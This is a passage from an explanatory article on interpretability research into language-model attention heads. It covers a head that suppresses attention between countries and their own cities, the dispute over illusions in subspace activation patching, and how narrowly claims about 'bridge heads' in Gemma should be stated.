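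A third head is closer to the capital puzzles because it responds to places and their countries. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. When processing the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any other 98% of the time.

The head's query and key vectors explain this. With the averages subtracted, the query for a country had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was 0.17, so the head's matrices had reversed its sign, which suppressed attention from the country to those cities.

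On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, taken from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they used the other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The lower weight for Zambia supports suppression of a matching country, but the drop from 0.87 to 0.27 shows that something else about "Ivory Coast" also mattered.

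Someone might call this an odd-one-out head after seeing only the lists of cities, or a country head after seeing only the country vectors, but neither label would predict its behaviour on ordinary text very well. Such checks have become easier since Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the tool was available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

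### Patching part of a component

If one head carries several kinds of information, researchers can patch only the part that carries the country by choosing a direction in the head's output and replacing the value only along that direction. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* explains how such a patch can activate a normally dormant pathway, as it did in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small.

The paper combines two directions. One differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but doesn't normally differ between the prompts:

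$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

Patching along $v$ reads the difference from the first direction and writes part of it into the second.

A toy network from the paper shows this with numbers. It turns an input $x$ into three internal values, $(x, 0, x)$, and then adds twice the second value to the third. The output is therefore $x$, and only the third value normally carries it. Suppose the receiving input is 1 and the donor input is 5:

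| What the patch replaces | Internal values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction combining the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three values | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the combined direction produces the donor's output, although the third value doesn't change. The patch sets the second value to 2, which never happens in an ordinary run.

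Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion and regard it as a fact about how networks spread information over many values. They also argue that Makelov et al.'s test for illusions can reject a genuine pathway. The test removes the part of the patched direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. When they apply it to the third value, which does carry the signal, the output reaches only 1.8 instead of 5.

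This counterexample depends on the length of the direction left after the removal. Wu and colleagues leave its length below one, although they say the original code rescales it to one. With rescaling, the output is 5, so the third value passes. But the combined direction also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish a genuine pathway from a dormant one in this network.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. In the "John and Mary" task, patching the directions found in MLP layers changed the answer as intended at most 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 got 91.6% of the ordinary prompts right. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper relied instead on partial shifts in the logits, which can be real even when the answer stays the same.

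The problem doesn't apply in this form to patching whole heads, because a whole-head patch inserts a value that the same head produced on an ordinary prompt, so it can't create an unnatural mixture inside the head. In the toy network, patching one value at a time correctly identifies the third. This reasoning doesn't cover the multiplied patches in Gemma, because doubling a head's output may produce a value that never occurs normally.

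But a head is only one part of its layer, and patching it alone can still separate effects that normally cancel. Wu and colleagues mention a network that computes $x - x + x$. Suppose a separate head supplies each term. If the receiving input is 1 and the donor input is 5, patching either the first or the third head changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching by itself can't establish which of these two heads carries the signal and which cancels the second head, because both descriptions fit the network equally well.

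### What the label "bridge head" can mean

Whether it matters that several circuits fit depends on the goal. One working set of heads is enough to change an answer from Rome to Ottawa, but stopping a model from using the concept of Canada at all would require finding every route that carries it. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation needs only to predict behaviour or help control it. They compare competing circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

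A circuit that fails to reproduce the model on some ordinary sentences can also predict new behavior. According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, GPT-2 small finds the right name partly by detecting which name appears twice, so the researchers expected that mentioning the right name a second time would cause errors. When they did this, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of the wrong name instead gave a rate of 0.4%, so longer sentences alone don't explain the rise.

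*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* suggests defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Every task would then have a single circuit by definition, and the difficult question would be which prompts belong to each task. For the capital puzzles, it seems more useful to keep the ordinary meaning of the task and state which prompts a claim covers. Stating the prompts also makes the claim easier to refute, which fits the recent calls Barez and colleagues describe for falsifiable and reproducible claims in interpretability research.

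A claim of this kind would be that, in English puzzles made of comma-separated pairs, replacing the output of heads 30 and 31 of layer 24 at the last position often moves Gemma's answer to the donor's country. This can be true even if other heads also carry the country, or if these heads have unrelated functions on other inputs.

To justify using the label "bridge head" more widely, researchers could repeat the search on fresh prompts and with the question worded in several ways. If the searches returned different heads, they could test each set on the other wordings, since different sets may still perform the same function. They could also examine what the heads do in ordinary text that mentions cities but doesn't ask about countries. If the heads carried "Canada" from Oshawa there as well, the label would describe their general function rather than one limited to questions whose answer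 depends on the country.
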